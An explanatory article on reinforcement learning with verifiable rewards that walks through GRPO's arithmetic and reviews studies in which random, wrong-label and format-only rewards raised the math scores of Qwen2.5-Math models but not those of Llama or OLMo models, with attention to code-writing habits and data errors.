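# Why random and wrong rewards raised the math scores of some language models

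## How models are trained on answers that can be checked

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model on its own answers. The model answers a question many times, a program checks each answer against a known solution, and the training raises the probability of the answers that passed. Developers use it mainly for mathematics and programming, where a program can check whether an answer is right. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) replaced the check with signals that had little or nothing to do with correctness, such as a coin toss, and the math scores of some models rose almost as much as under the real check. Researchers still disagree about why. Their explanations involve how the training converts a reward into a change in the model, and what the model could do before the training.

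### Pretraining, base models and instruction tuning

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the text so far, and a sampler picks the next token. In reinforcement learning, these probabilities are called the model's policy. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

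Most of those probabilities come from pretraining, in which developers have the model predict the next token across a very large body of text and adjust its parameters when the prediction is off. Developers pretrained the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model on about 3.9 trillion tokens, most of them from the web, according to *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026). They then trained it for a shorter stage, called mid-training, on a curated mixture with more high-quality and task-focused data.

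A base model has been trained to continue text but not to follow instructions. Given a math problem, it will often solve it, since solutions tend to follow problems in the text it learned from, but it may also ramble or write another problem. Instruction tuning turns a base model into an "instruct" model by training it further on requests paired with good responses, formatted with a fixed dialogue template whose markers separate the user's turn from the model's. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, point out that the base versions of Qwen2.5, Alibaba's model family, were trained without such a template. Many of the experiments with odd rewards start from base models.

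### The loop

RLVR is a loop of sampling, scoring and updating. Shao and colleagues used numbers typical of this literature. In each round, their program took 64 math questions and sampled 16 rollouts (complete answers, including the reasoning) for each, or 1,024 in total. A checker gave each rollout a reward of 1 or 0. The program then updated the model's parameters in eight small steps, each using 128 of the rollouts, and started the next round with the updated model.

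The standard reward here is the ground-truth reward, which is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. The model is usually instructed to put its final answer in a marked box so that the checker can find it. The checker ignores everything outside the box, so a rollout that makes two mistakes but still reaches the right number earns the same reward as one with no mistakes. This method needs only a list of questions with their answers, not worked solutions or a second neural network trained to judge quality.

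### GRPO and the advantage

Most of these studies update the model with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. An older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second network, about as large as the model itself, to estimate the expected reward, and then compares each answer's reward with that estimate. GRPO does not need this second network because it compares each answer's reward with the rewards of other answers to the same question.

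For a group of G rollouts with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of rollout i is

A_i = (r_i − m) / s

where m is the group's average reward and s the group's standard deviation. If all the rewards are equal, s is zero and the algorithm sets every advantage to zero. A positive advantage means that the update makes the rollout more likely, a negative one less likely.

For example, four rollouts for the question "What is 17 × 6?" might end in 102, 96, 112 and 102. Scoring them by correctness gives rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1. The average and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. If the last rollout had ended in 107 instead, the rewards would be 1, 0, 0 and 0, with an average of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. The advantages would then be about +1.73 for the right answer and −0.58 for each wrong one. A right answer is therefore reinforced more strongly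 when it is rare within its group. A question has no effect on the model if all four rollouts succeed or all four fail.

GRPO in this form applies the same advantage to every token of a rollout. It cannot reward the good steps of a solution and penalize the bad ones, so everything else in a rewarded rollout, such as its layout, choice of method or use of Python, becomes more likely along with the answer.

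### The ratio and the clip

Because the program makes several updates from one batch of rollouts, the model soon differs from the version that wrote them. GRPO keeps track of the difference with a ratio for each token:

ρ = (the token's probability now) / (its probability when the model wrote the rollout)

At the first of the eight updates every ratio is 1. After that the ratios spread out. The quantity that the update tries to increase is, for each token,

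min( ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

averaged over tokens and rollouts. The clip function leaves ρ alone inside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε and cuts it off at the ends. Shao and colleagues set the threshold ε to 0.2, as did Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*.

If a token had a probability of 0.30 when the model wrote it and its rollout has a positive advantage, the update pushes the probability up. Once the probability passes 0.36 (a ratio of 1.2), the expression stops growing and the push disappears. If the advantage is negative, the downward push disappears below 0.24. Clipping therefore limits the incentive to change the probability, but as Mao and colleagues note, updates for other tokens can still move it past these limits. Clipping has no effect when the ratio is exactly 1, as it is in a program that makes only one update per batch.

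The original GRPO objective also penalizes the model for drifting from a frozen reference copy of itself. Shao et al. and Chen et al. both set this penalty to zero, so it cannot have caused the score gains in their experiments.

### What the studies measure

Two quantities besides plain accuracy recur in the dispute. Policy entropy measures how varied the model's sampled outputs are. For a given question x it is

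H = − Σ π(y | x) · log π(y | x)

where π(y | x) is the probability of answer y and the sum runs over all possible answers. A model that splits its probability evenly between two answers has an entropy of 0.69 (with natural logarithms); one that gives 99 percent to one of them has 0.06. Nobody can sum over all possible texts, so in practice researchers often average the entropy of the next-token probabilities along sampled answers. Low entropy means that the model nearly always writes the same thing. The thing may be wrong.

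Pass@k is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If the chance of solving a given problem in one attempt is p, the chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k, and pass@k averages this over the problems. A model with a 10 percent chance of solving a problem in one attempt has about an 81 percent chance of solving it at least once in sixteen. The gap between pass@1 and pass@16 therefore roughly measures the correct answers a model can produce but usually doesn't. Wu and colleagues use the starting model's pass@16 as a plausible ceiling on what it could do before any training.

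Most of the scores come from four sets of competition-style problems:

- MATH-500, with 500 problems in algebra, number theory and other fields, a standard subset of the larger MATH dataset.
- AMC, with 83 problems from the American Mathematics Competitions.
- AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, with 30 problems each from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a harder contest for high-school students.

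One problem is worth 0.2 points on MATH-500 but 3.3 points on a 30-problem AIME test. Shao and colleagues average eight attempts per problem on AMC and AIME, which reduces random variation from sampling, but thirty problems is still a small sample. A checker that looks only at the final answer also accepts some answers that are right by accident. Wu and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 had earned credit for one AIME 2025 problem through faulty reasoning. Unlike the other tests, AIME 2025 has questions newer than the training data of all the models that Shao and colleagues tested.

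Shao and colleagues trained ten models of at most 8 billion parameters each, from three developers. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 is a general-purpose family, and Qwen2.5-Math is a related family with extra training in mathematics. Both have openly available weights and strong scores, and researchers working on RLVR had largely adopted them as the default models for experiments. The models from Meta's Llama 3 family are Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and Llama 3.2 with 3 billion, each in a base and an instruct version. OLMo 2 comes from the Allen Institute for AI, which also publishes the training data, so outsiders can search it for the source of a model's habits. The training questions came from DeepScaleR, a separate collection of math problems.

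### What happens when a coin sets the reward

If a fair coin sets the rewards instead, the four rollouts still end in 102, 96, 112 and 102, but each gets 1 for heads and 0 for tails, whatever its answer. If the second and third rollouts get heads, the advantages are −1, +1, +1 and −1, and the update pushes the model towards both wrong answers and away from both right ones. If only the third gets heads, the answer 112 has an advantage of +1.73 and the other three have −0.58. Other tosses push the model towards the right answers.

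Four coins have sixteen equally likely outcomes, few enough to list. The table shows what happens to one rollout, say the first, in all of them.

| Heads in the group | Outcomes | Advantage if the first rollout gets heads | Advantage if it gets tails | Sum over outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | none | 0 (1 outcome) | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | +1.73 (1 outcome) | −0.58 (3 outcomes) | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | +1 (3 outcomes) | −1 (3 outcomes) | 0 |
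| 3 | 4 | +0.58 (3 outcomes) | −1.73 (1 outcome) | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 (1 outcome) | none | 0 |

Every row cancels, so the expected advantage is zero. This holds in general because subtracting the group's average makes the advantages in any group add up to zero. When a coin toss decides the rewards, all G rollouts have the same expected advantage, and since these equal values add up to zero, each must be zero. Shao and colleagues give this derivation for a coin of any bias. For a fair coin, Chen and colleagues prove the stronger result that the advantages are distributed symmetrically around zero.

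Without clipping, each token contributes its advantage multiplied by the direction in which the parameters would have to move to make that token more likely. The coin flip is independent of the text, so the expected value of this product is the expected advantage multiplied by the expected direction. The expected advantage is zero, so the expected update is zero too. Equivalently, the average reward is one half whatever the model writes, so changing the parameters cannot raise it.

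Mao and colleagues describe the same independence in terms of information. If coin tosses decide the rewards and nobody consults the answer key when choosing inputs or deciding when to stop, replacing the key with any other would not change the probability of any possible training run. An incorrect-label reward, which rewards matching a chosen wrong answer, does not meet this condition because it still depends on the answer's content.

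Shao and colleagues reject the idea that Qwen2.5-Math learns from random rewards because it gets many of the training questions right, so that most of the rewarded rollouts are correct. In GRPO, a reward of 0 is a penalty whenever another rollout in the group got a 1, so a coin flip penalises correct answers as well as rewarding them. Suppose that 12 of 16 rollouts are right. On average, the coin rewards six right answers and two wrong ones, and penalises the same number of each, so the correct answers are pushed down as much as up. Under the ground-truth reward, each right answer in the same group would get +0.58 and each wrong one −1.73.

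Coin-toss rewards still change the model, even though the expected update is zero. For groups of sixteen answers, Chen and colleagues put the typical size of a coin-toss advantage, ignoring its sign, at about 0.97, so each update pushes the model in an arbitrary direction and a long run resembles a random walk. The zero average describes only the expected direction of a single step. Accuracy is not a linear function of the parameters, so steps that cancel on average could in principle still shift it over hundreds of updates. The argument also leaves out clipping, which treats upward and downward pushes differently. Whether that is enough to turn noise into a consistent direction is one of the main points in dispute.

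Shao and colleagues found that random rewards raised the MATH-500 score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for the ground-truth reward. The arithmetic above gives no reason to expect random rewards to improve a model's mathematics, and a researcher might reasonably have included them only as a control that should have no effect.

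## The 2025 experiments with random, wrong and format-only rewards

The experiment with random rewards came at the end of a series. In two papers from April 2025, other researchers reported large gains from training Qwen models with very little supervision. These results led Shao and colleagues to ask how uninformative a reward could become before the gains stopped.

### One example, or no answers at all

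*Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) reported that RLVR on a single math question could match RLVR on thousands. It proposed that the base model already had the reasoning ability and very little data was enough to bring it out.

*TTRL* (2025), short for test-time reinforcement learning, trained models on test questions without using the answers. It sampled many answers to each question and treated the most common final answer as correct. Every rollout that ended in that answer got a reward of 1, and the others got 0. For example, four rollouts that ended in 102, 96, 112 and 102 would get 1, 0, 0 and 1, the same rewards an answer key would give if 102 were correct. Models trained this way performed nearly as well as models trained on the same test questions with the true answers.

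A majority vote is a weak reward, but it carries information. If a model gives the right answer more often than any single wrong one, the vote picks the right answer, even when most of the samples are wrong. If a wrong answer is the most common, the vote rewards that answer instead. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that researchers have since documented TTRL runs that failed or collapsed, and that the field lacked a formal account of when the votes are reliable.

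Nathan Lambert, a co-author of *Spurious Rewards*, discussed earlier RLVR results in *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, a post in the newsletter Interconnects that accompanied the paper's first release on 27 May 2025. He had thought that small-scale RLVR mainly taught models to format their answers properly, and that this explained most of those results. Most of them also came from Qwen2.5 models, so it was unclear whether they would hold for others.

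### The five rewards

Shao and colleagues varied the reward from run to run but kept the GRPO setup described above, with a constant learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷. A run took about a day on eight A100 GPUs, and the headline scores come from step 300.

- The ground-truth reward was the standard check of the final answer.
- For the majority-vote reward, the model answered every training question 64 times before training began, and its most common answer became the label. These labels stayed fixed, whereas TTRL recomputes them as the model changes.
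- The format reward was 1 if the rollout contained at least one answer box with something in it. The default prompt for Qwen2.5-Math asks for the box, so this reward mainly checks that the model followed the prompt.
- The incorrect-label reward used majority-vote labels too, but only for the questions on which the vote was wrong. A rollout got 1 for matching the wrong answer.
- The random reward was a fair coin toss.

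The incorrect-label reward uses only the wrong labels from the majority-vote reward. The model was already likely to give these answers, since each was the most common one among its own samples. The incorrect-label run also used fewer and presumably harder questions than the other runs, so the reward was not the only difference between them.

### Results for Qwen2.5-Math

Qwen2.5-Math-7B started at 49.4 percent on MATH-500, a figure that other researchers later disputed. The table gives the model's percentage scores halfway through training and at the end. The final scores are averages over the last ten steps.

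| Reward | Step 150 | Step 300 | Gain over the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | 78.2 | 78.5 | +29.1 |
| Majority vote | 76.4 | 76.5 | +27.1 |
| Incorrect label | 73.6 | 73.5 | +24.1 |
| Random | 65.0 | 70.8 | +21.4 |
| Format | 71.4 | 63.2 | +13.8 |

The model rewarded only for wrong answers finished five points below the one rewarded for right answers. The random reward produced almost three quarters of the gain from rewarding right answers. Shao and colleagues also trained the model on a single correctly labelled example, which produced a gain of 26.0 points. With most rewards, the bulk of the improvement came within the first 50 steps, but the random reward took longer. They repeated the random-reward run with several random seeds and found consistent gains.

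The order at the bottom of the table depends on when training stops. At step 150 the format reward was more than six points ahead of the random reward. By step 300 the format reward's score had fallen about eight points, while the random reward's had risen almost six. The halfway scores don't support the conclusion that a random reward works better than a format reward, though the headline figures alone might suggest it.

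The figures also changed between releases. The May post in Interconnects gave gains of 24.6 points for ground truth, 21.2 for incorrect labels, 19.8 for format and 15.8 for random. An intermediate draft by Shao and colleagues had 28.8, 24.6, 16.4 and 21.4 for the same rewards in the same order, and the June paper had the figures in the table. The revision of February 2026 still gives 29.1 for ground truth and 21.4 for random. The main finding holds despite these changes, but they are a reason not to read much into a gap of three or four points between two rewards. Shao and colleagues also warn in the notes to their code that exact scores depend on the type of GPU used in the evaluation, even with sampling turned off.

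The curves accompanying the June text show gains on AMC for all five rewards, but the size of those gains is unclear. The text gives them as 13.8 points for format rewards, 24.1 for incorrect-label rewards and 21.4 for random rewards. These figures are identical to the MATH-500 gains, although MATH-500 is a different test with a different scoring method, so they are almost certainly a copying error.

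The smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which started at 36.2 percent on MATH-500, responded much as the larger model did to every reward except the random one. Its gains from random rewards appeared only after about 100 steps and reached just 4.9 points on AMC. Shao and colleagues saw a similarly weak effect in other small models and suggest that larger models retain more from pretraining that a spurious reward can bring out.

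### Changing the odds of the coin

To test whether a fair coin was a special case, Shao and colleagues retrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards that were 1 with probability 0.7, 0.5, 0.3, 0.001 or 0.

The last of these is a control, since equal rewards leave the model unchanged. The score stayed flat, which confirms that the improvement needs unequal rewards and does not come from another part of the training program. With each of the other four probabilities, the score on MATH-500 fluctuated at first, then rose by 15 to 20 points and stayed there. The probability affected how soon the rise came. Shao and colleagues call these results comparable to those of ground-truth rewards, which is generous, since ground-truth rewards raised the score by 29.1 points.

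In the run with a reward probability of 0.001, an average of about one of the 1,024 rollouts in each round gets a reward. In more than a third of the rounds, none does, and the model doesn't change. When one rollout is rewarded, its advantage is +3.87, and each of the other fifteen answers to that question has an advantage of −0.26. The remaining 63 questions have no effect. Over 250 rounds, roughly 250 rollouts are rewarded, all chosen at random. These rewards seem unlikely to have taught the model any mathematics. It seems more likely that the model needed only a small change to score much higher, but this doesn't explain why random rewards so reliably change it in a helpful direction.

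### Eight other models

The same rewards had very different effects outside the Qwen family. Shao and colleagues trained eight more models with the same settings.

The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B started at 41.6 percent on MATH-500. Ground-truth, majority-vote and incorrect-label rewards raised its score by 30.6 points on average, more than the math model gained. The format reward also clearly helped, but the random reward did not. Qwen2.5-1.5B started at only 3.0 percent and followed the same pattern. Its low starting score probably reflects how the model presents its answers more than what it can solve.

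OLMo2-7B started at 9.0 percent. It improved substantially only with the ground-truth reward, by about 15 points, and its scores stayed roughly flat with spurious rewards. OLMo2-7B-SFT, an instruction-tuned version of the same model, started at 21.4 percent. It also improved significantly only with the ground-truth reward, and the format and incorrect-label rewards lowered its score.

Of the four Llama models, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct did best. It started at 36.8 percent and gained from the more informative rewards, but the random reward lowered its score by 6.4 points. Llama 3.2 3B Instruct had the same starting score and did not show the gains from spurious rewards seen in Qwen models. The two Llama base models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B, also gained little or nothing from spurious rewards.

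Models from the same family behaved alike, which Shao and colleagues take as a sign that the cause lies in pretraining data, since such models largely share it. In particular, they point to the Qwen2.5-Math models' habit of writing Python in their solutions, which became more frequent during training. However, they trained all ten models with the same settings, and settings that suit one family may not suit another. A flat curve for Llama or OLMo shows that this recipe did not work on that model, but does not rule out that another recipe with a spurious reward could.

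Shao and colleagues also trained all ten models with the two April methods, TTRL, using its published code, and the one-example method. Both gave strong gains on Qwen models and, with few exceptions, no gains on the others. But the one-example reruns used the same training question for every model, although the method's inventors had suggested that different models may need different questions. The reruns also left out a term of the original objective that encourages varied outputs. Qwen2.5-7B reached 54.8 percent on MATH-500 in the rerun, while the model that the original researchers had released scored 71.2 percent when Shao and colleagues evaluated it. Differences in setup can therefore lower the score by about 16 points even on a Qwen model, and some of the failures on Llama and OLMo may also come from untuned settings.

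The experiments also included three models that had already gone through reinforcement learning. The instruct versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen2.5-7B hardly improved with any reward, including the ground-truth one, perhaps because their developers' training had already produced the available gains. Tülu 3, which the Allen Institute for AI built on Llama 3.1 8B, behaved much like that Llama model, with small gains from true labels. Spurious rewards therefore seem to raise scores only in Qwen models that still have room to improve.

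Based on these results, Shao and colleagues recommend testing any new RLVR method on several model families and including a spurious reward as a control. Random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by more than 20 points, so a 20-point gain on that model from a new reward does not show that the reward carries useful information.

### Older and newer competition problems

AIME 2025, unlike AIME 2024, is newer than all the models. If spurious rewards made a model better at mathematics in general, the gains should appear on both tests.

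On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 15.3 points with the ground-truth reward, 10.3 with the format reward, and 10.2 with either the incorrect-label or the random reward. Ten points is about three extra problems. On AIME 2025, the ground-truth reward kept a clear advantage, while results with the other rewards ranged from a loss of 0.4 points to a gain of 4.5, which is little more than one extra problem. Shao and colleagues caution that differences under about two points may not be meaningful on a test this small.

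They suggest that the 2025 questions lie further from what Qwen learned in pretraining, so a reward that only brings out existing knowledge helps less. The same pattern would appear if the model had seen the 2024 questions, or their answers, during pretraining. The 2025 test may also be harder for these models, since scores and gains were lower on it for all of them. The AIME results alone can't distinguish between these explanations, but they are evidence against the idea that random rewards broadly improve mathematical skill.

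Only three of the eight other models showed notable AIME gains from any reward. The two Qwen2.5 models improved with some of the weak and spurious rewards, such as the format reward for the 1.5B model and incorrect labels for the 7B model. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct improved only with ground-truth and majority-vote rewards.

### Why wrong labels might help

The incorrect-label result is puzzling because one would expect such labels to make the model worse. They never reward a right answer, and they penalise one whenever another rollout in the group matches the label. Coin-toss rewards, by contrast, treat right and wrong answers alike.

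Shao and colleagues offer two guesses about why wrong labels helped. The first is that many wrong labels are close to the right answer. Suppose the label for 17 × 6 is 112 instead of 102. A rollout that arrives at 112 probably set up the multiplication correctly and made a mistake in carrying. GRPO reinforces its several good steps along with the bad one. A rollout that went off topic or answered a different question gets no reward.

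The second guess is that the incorrect-label reward also rewards format indirectly. A rollout can match a label, right or wrong, only if it finishes and states an answer the checker can read. About a fifth of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers on MATH-500 didn't do this before training, which left room for an easy gain. In slides for a talk on the paper, Shao and colleagues add a third possibility, that a few of the "wrong" labels were variants of the right answer that the answer-matching software didn't recognise.

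Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, inspected 20 random labels from the same set of supposedly incorrect ones and found that eight were correct. Some problems had several valid answers, of which the answer key listed only one. In other cases the label and the key expressed the same value in different forms. Zhu and Kang then had GPT-5 Pro list all the valid answers to each problem, and used matching software and a second GPT-5 model to compare the labels with those lists. They removed 16.4 percent of the data, which left 12,769 problems with labels that were actually wrong.

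Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 when trained on the cleaned set than when trained on correct labels, 8.5 points lower on AMC, and 10.0 points lower on AIME. In the original experiments, the MATH-500 gap was five points. Training on the cleaned labels worked no better than training with a plain format reward, and on some tests it worked worse.

This result fits the hidden format reward explanation well and gives the near-miss idea little support. The cleaning removed correct labels but kept the near misses. If the model were learning something from partly right solutions beyond how to present an answer, the cleaned labels should have beaten the format reward. In Shao and colleagues' results, incorrect labels did beat the format reward by ten points at step 300, but they led by only about two at step 150, and most of the later gap came from the format run's decline. Zhu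 and Kang used a learning rate ten times higher, so the two studies are not directly comparable, and the evidence weakens the near-miss idea but does not refute it.

Zhu and Kang also tried labels unrelated to the problem, such as a random whole number from 1 to 1,000. The model ended up 6.7 to 27.8 points worse than before training. This is consistent with the coin-toss result because the two rewards work differently. A coin toss gives a wild guess and a careful solution the same chance of a reward, whereas a fixed random number rewards only rollouts that state that number, which a careful solution will almost never do.

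Zhu and Kang also call the earlier findings about noisy training data invalid. They make a good case that the published gain from the incorrect-label reward was too large. But the format and coin-toss rewards use no labels, so label errors cannot explain why they raised the scores.

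## The view that training amplified a habit learned in pretraining

Shao and colleagues attribute the gains to what Qwen2.5-Math could already do. On their account, the model learned more than one way of solving math problems in pretraining. One way worked much better than the others, but the model used it only part of the time. Training made the model use it more often, which would raise the score even if the model learned no new mathematics.

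This view would explain much of the evidence from the 2025 experiments. If training only has to shift a model's preference among methods it already has, a single training example could be enough, as could rewarding one answer in a thousand. A model that never learned a better method in pretraining has nothing to shift to, which would explain why the scores of Llama and OLMo stayed flat. It is less obvious why random rewards would favour the better method. Shao and colleagues argue that the clipping rule favours whatever the model already does often, and in Qwen2.5-Math the common method happens to be the better one.

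Lambert, in Interconnects, links these results to what he calls the Elicitation Theory, the idea that training after pretraining mostly extracts useful behaviours the model already has. In a lay summary of the 2026 version of their paper, Shao and colleagues state that amplifying such a behaviour can improve benchmark scores without teaching the model new reasoning skills. They studied code reasoning most closely, in which the model writes Python inside its solution and predicts what the program would print. They present it as a case study and do not claim it explains everything.

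### A solution with a predicted output

One MATH-500 question asks for the distance between the points (2, −6) and (−4, 3) in simplest radical form. Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote out the distance formula, announced that it would compute the result in Python, and produced a short program. In condensed form, the program is:

```python
import math
dx, dy = -4 - 2, 3 - (-6)
print(math.sqrt(dx**2 + dy**2))
```

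The model wrote the program's output, 10.816653826391969, below the program. The program was never run. The model generated the digits as ordinary text, and they are correct to sixteen significant figures. It then worked out without code that √(36 + 81) = √117 = 3√13, and gave this as its final answer, which is correct.

The program contributed little here, since the final answer comes from the algebra after it. In another example, which asks for 999 in base six, the final answer was the predicted output, which was slightly wrong (4323 instead of 4343). Shao and colleagues count an answer as code reasoning if it contains the word "python", so both examples count equally. Their figures therefore measure a style of answer, whether the program contributes a lot to the solution or almost nothing.

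Alibaba has not released the data that would show where the habit came from. According to the *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report* (2024), the developers continued pretraining these models on a large mathematical corpus that included text written by earlier Qwen models. Lambert suspects the developers used mathematical software to prepare some of this synthetic data. A model trained on solutions that include programs and their real outputs would learn to imitate both.

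The model's behaviour also supports this view. When Shao and colleagues changed the number in the base-six question to 1000, 998 or 100, the model wrote much the same program. When they reworded three versions as a story about counting objects with only the digits 0 to 5, its answers still treated the problem as the same conversion but used no code. Shao and colleagues infer that the habit depends on how closely a question resembles training examples that had code solutions. Such sensitivity to wording would also fit a rival explanation, that the model had memorised benchmark questions.

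### Where code helps and where it hurts

Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B included code in 325 of its 500 answers on MATH-500. It got 60.9 percent of those right, compared with 28.0 percent of the 175 answers without code. Only three other models in the study wrote code on this test. The table gives percentages for all four before training.

| Model | Answers with code | Accuracy with code | Accuracy without code |
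|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 65.0 | 60.9 | 28.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 53.6 | 52.6 | 17.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.2 | 39.9 | 61.5 |
| OLMo2-7B-SFT | 98.0 | 21.0 | 40.0 |

A table in the first version of the paper has 35.0 percent instead of 28.0, almost certainly by mistake. A model's overall score must equal the average of its two accuracies, weighted by how often it uses each style. With 28.0 percent, the result is 0.65 × 60.9 + 0.35 × 28.0 = 49.4, which is the reported score. With 35.0 percent, it would be 51.8. The same calculation gives the reported scores for the models in the other three rows.

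Shao and colleagues sort the models into those whose code helps them, those whose code hurts them ("Bad-Code" models), and those that write no code. Code helps both Qwen2.5-Math models. The Bad-Code models, Qwen2.5-7B and OLMo2-7B-SFT, write code almost all the time, although they do better without it. The Llama models, OLMo2-7B and Qwen2.5-1.5B write no code.

Qwen2.5-7B provides a good test of the theory. If random rewards strengthen whatever a model does most, they should help Qwen2.5-Math but not Qwen2.5-7B, whose dominant habit, writing code, makes its answers worse. The original experiments found this pattern. Ground-truth, majority-vote and even incorrect-label rewards, which all carry some information, reduced Qwen2.5-7B's use of code and raised its score.

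The accuracies without code in the last two rows of the table should be read with caution because they are based on very few answers, 39 for Qwen2.5-7B and 10 for OLMo2-7B-SFT. The models were also free to use code or not on each problem, so Qwen2.5-Math-7B may write code mainly for easier problems. If so, the 33-point gap would be weak evidence of how much code affects its accuracy. Comparing the same problems before and after training partly avoids this bias.

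### The same 500 problems before and after

Training made Qwen2.5-Math-7B write code more often. With every reward except the random one, the share of answers containing code reached about 90 percent within 15 steps. With random rewards, it rose more slowly but eventually reached 95.6 percent. The share later declined only under ground-truth rewards. Accuracy rose along with code use, but this is a correlation over time, and both increases could have a common cause.

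To measure how much of the gain came from changes of style, Shao and colleagues divided the problems into four groups, depending on whether the model used code before training and whether it used code after 150 steps. They define the partial contribution of a group d as

C_d = (increase in right answers within d) / (increase in right answers over all 500 problems)

Averaged over the five rewards, problems where the model switched from language to code contributed 58.3 percent of the gain. For the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the figure was 78.7 percent. In Qwen2.5-7B, problems with the opposite switch, from code to language, contributed 93.9 percent of the gain, averaged over the rewards that changed the model's style.

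The contribution varies widely between rewards, which the 58.3 percent figure does not show. Recalculating it for each reward from the published group sizes and accuracies gives 25 percent for ground truth, 50 for majority vote, 59 for incorrect labels, 75 for format and 82 for random rewards. Switching to code therefore matters most for random rewards, whose effect most needs explaining, and much less when the reward is correct. The next table shows the underlying numbers of right answers for ground truth and random rewards.

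| Style before and after | Random: problems | Right before | Right after | Ground truth: problems | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, code | 268 | 164 | 155 | 165 | 105 | 119 |
| Code, language | 57 | 34 | 41 | 160 | 93 | 125 |
| Language, code | 142 | 34 | 98 | 72 | 20 | 56 |
| Language, language | 33 | 15 | 31 | 103 | 29 | 91 |
| All | 500 | 247 | 325 | 500 | 247 | 391 |

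After training with random rewards, the model solved 78 more problems than before, and problems where it switched from language to code accounted for 64 of them. It did slightly worse on the problems where it had used code all along. This is close to what the amplification theory predicts, since the model wrote more code without getting better at it. The results on the switched problems also address the worry about easy problems. The model had solved only 24 percent of them in language but solved 69 percent with code, so they were not especially hard.

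The bottom rows fit this view less well. On the 33 problems where the model used language both before and after training, its right answers rose from 15 to 31. It also got seven more right on the problems where it switched from code to language. Something improved its answers in language too, even though the reward was random.

The contribution score also counts everything that changed on those problems as an effect of the switch. Suppose the model used to ramble on a problem without stating an answer, and after training it writes a program and finishes with an answer. The score attributes the whole improvement to the switch to code, although the model may have improved because it now finishes. Separating the two effects requires changing the use of code directly.

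### Forcing, rewarding and forbidding code

In the simplest intervention, which needs no training, Shao and colleagues forced eight models to begin every answer with "Let's solve this using Python." The table shows the effect on the models' MATH-500 scores, in percent.

| Model | Code habit | Change | Normal opening | Forced opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | useful | +24.2 | 36.2 | 60.4 |
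| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | useful | +15.0 | 49.4 | 64.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | none | +10.0 | 3.0 | 13.0 |
| OLMo2-7B | none | −1.2 | 9.0 | 7.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | none | −21.6 | 36.8 | 15.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | none | −28.6 | 36.8 | 8.2 |
| OLMo2-7B-SFT | harmful | −2.8 | 21.4 | 18.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | harmful | −19.4 | 41.6 | 22.2 |

The pattern largely follows the grouping of the models, and for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, forcing answers to open with one sentence produced about 70 percent of the gain from 300 steps of training with random rewards. But the sentence seems to do more than change the style of the answers. Qwen2.5-7B already wrote code in 92 percent of its answers, and those answers were 39.9 percent accurate. If the forced opening had only raised the share with code to 100 percent, the model should have scored about 40, but it scored 22.2.

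Qwen2.5-Math-7B also responds strongly to openings that have nothing to do with code. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up post by the Spurious Rewards team, reports that putting a paragraph of meaningless Latin-like placeholder text before each question raised the untrained model's score by 19.4 points, more than the 15-point gain from the Python sentence. The placeholder text may itself have triggered more code, but its larger gain makes the Python result weaker evidence for the role of code. The finding still supports the broader claim, because the model could evidently solve many more problems than its starting score suggested before any training on rewards.

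Shao and colleagues also induced code through training, by giving an answer a reward of 1 if it contained the word "python" and 0 otherwise. After 20 steps, more than 99 percent of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers contained code. The Qwen2.5-Math models gained at least as much as they had from the forced opening, while the other models improved little. This result is stronger evidence than the result from the prompt, because the questions stayed the same and the reward targeted one word. It still doesn't isolate the effect of the code, since answers with code may also differ from other answers in other ways.

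In the opposite intervention, Shao and colleagues forbade code. They changed three of their rewards so that a rollout got 1 only if it met the original condition and did not contain "python". If code fully explained the gains from spurious rewards, those gains should have disappeared in Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

Banning code eliminated the gains from the format reward. With incorrect labels, the model gained as much on MATH-500, the main benchmark, as it had without the ban, but its gains on AMC and AIME shrank. Ground-truth rewards still raised scores under the ban.

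Wrong labels indirectly reward format, but this cannot explain the surviving gain, because the format reward stopped working under the same ban. One possible explanation is that some of the supposedly wrong labels were right, as Zhu and Kang later found, which would have given the model some information about correctness even when it answered in natural language. Shao and colleagues suggest instead that the reward may have brought out other useful habits.

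The ban helped the models whose use of code hurt their accuracy. OLMo2-7B-SFT had lost accuracy with the plain format and incorrect-label rewards, but gained 8.9 and 5.5 points respectively when the ban was added. A reward with no information about the right answer can improve even an OLMo model if it discourages a habit that hurts accuracy. This supports the general theory better than the Qwen results alone do.

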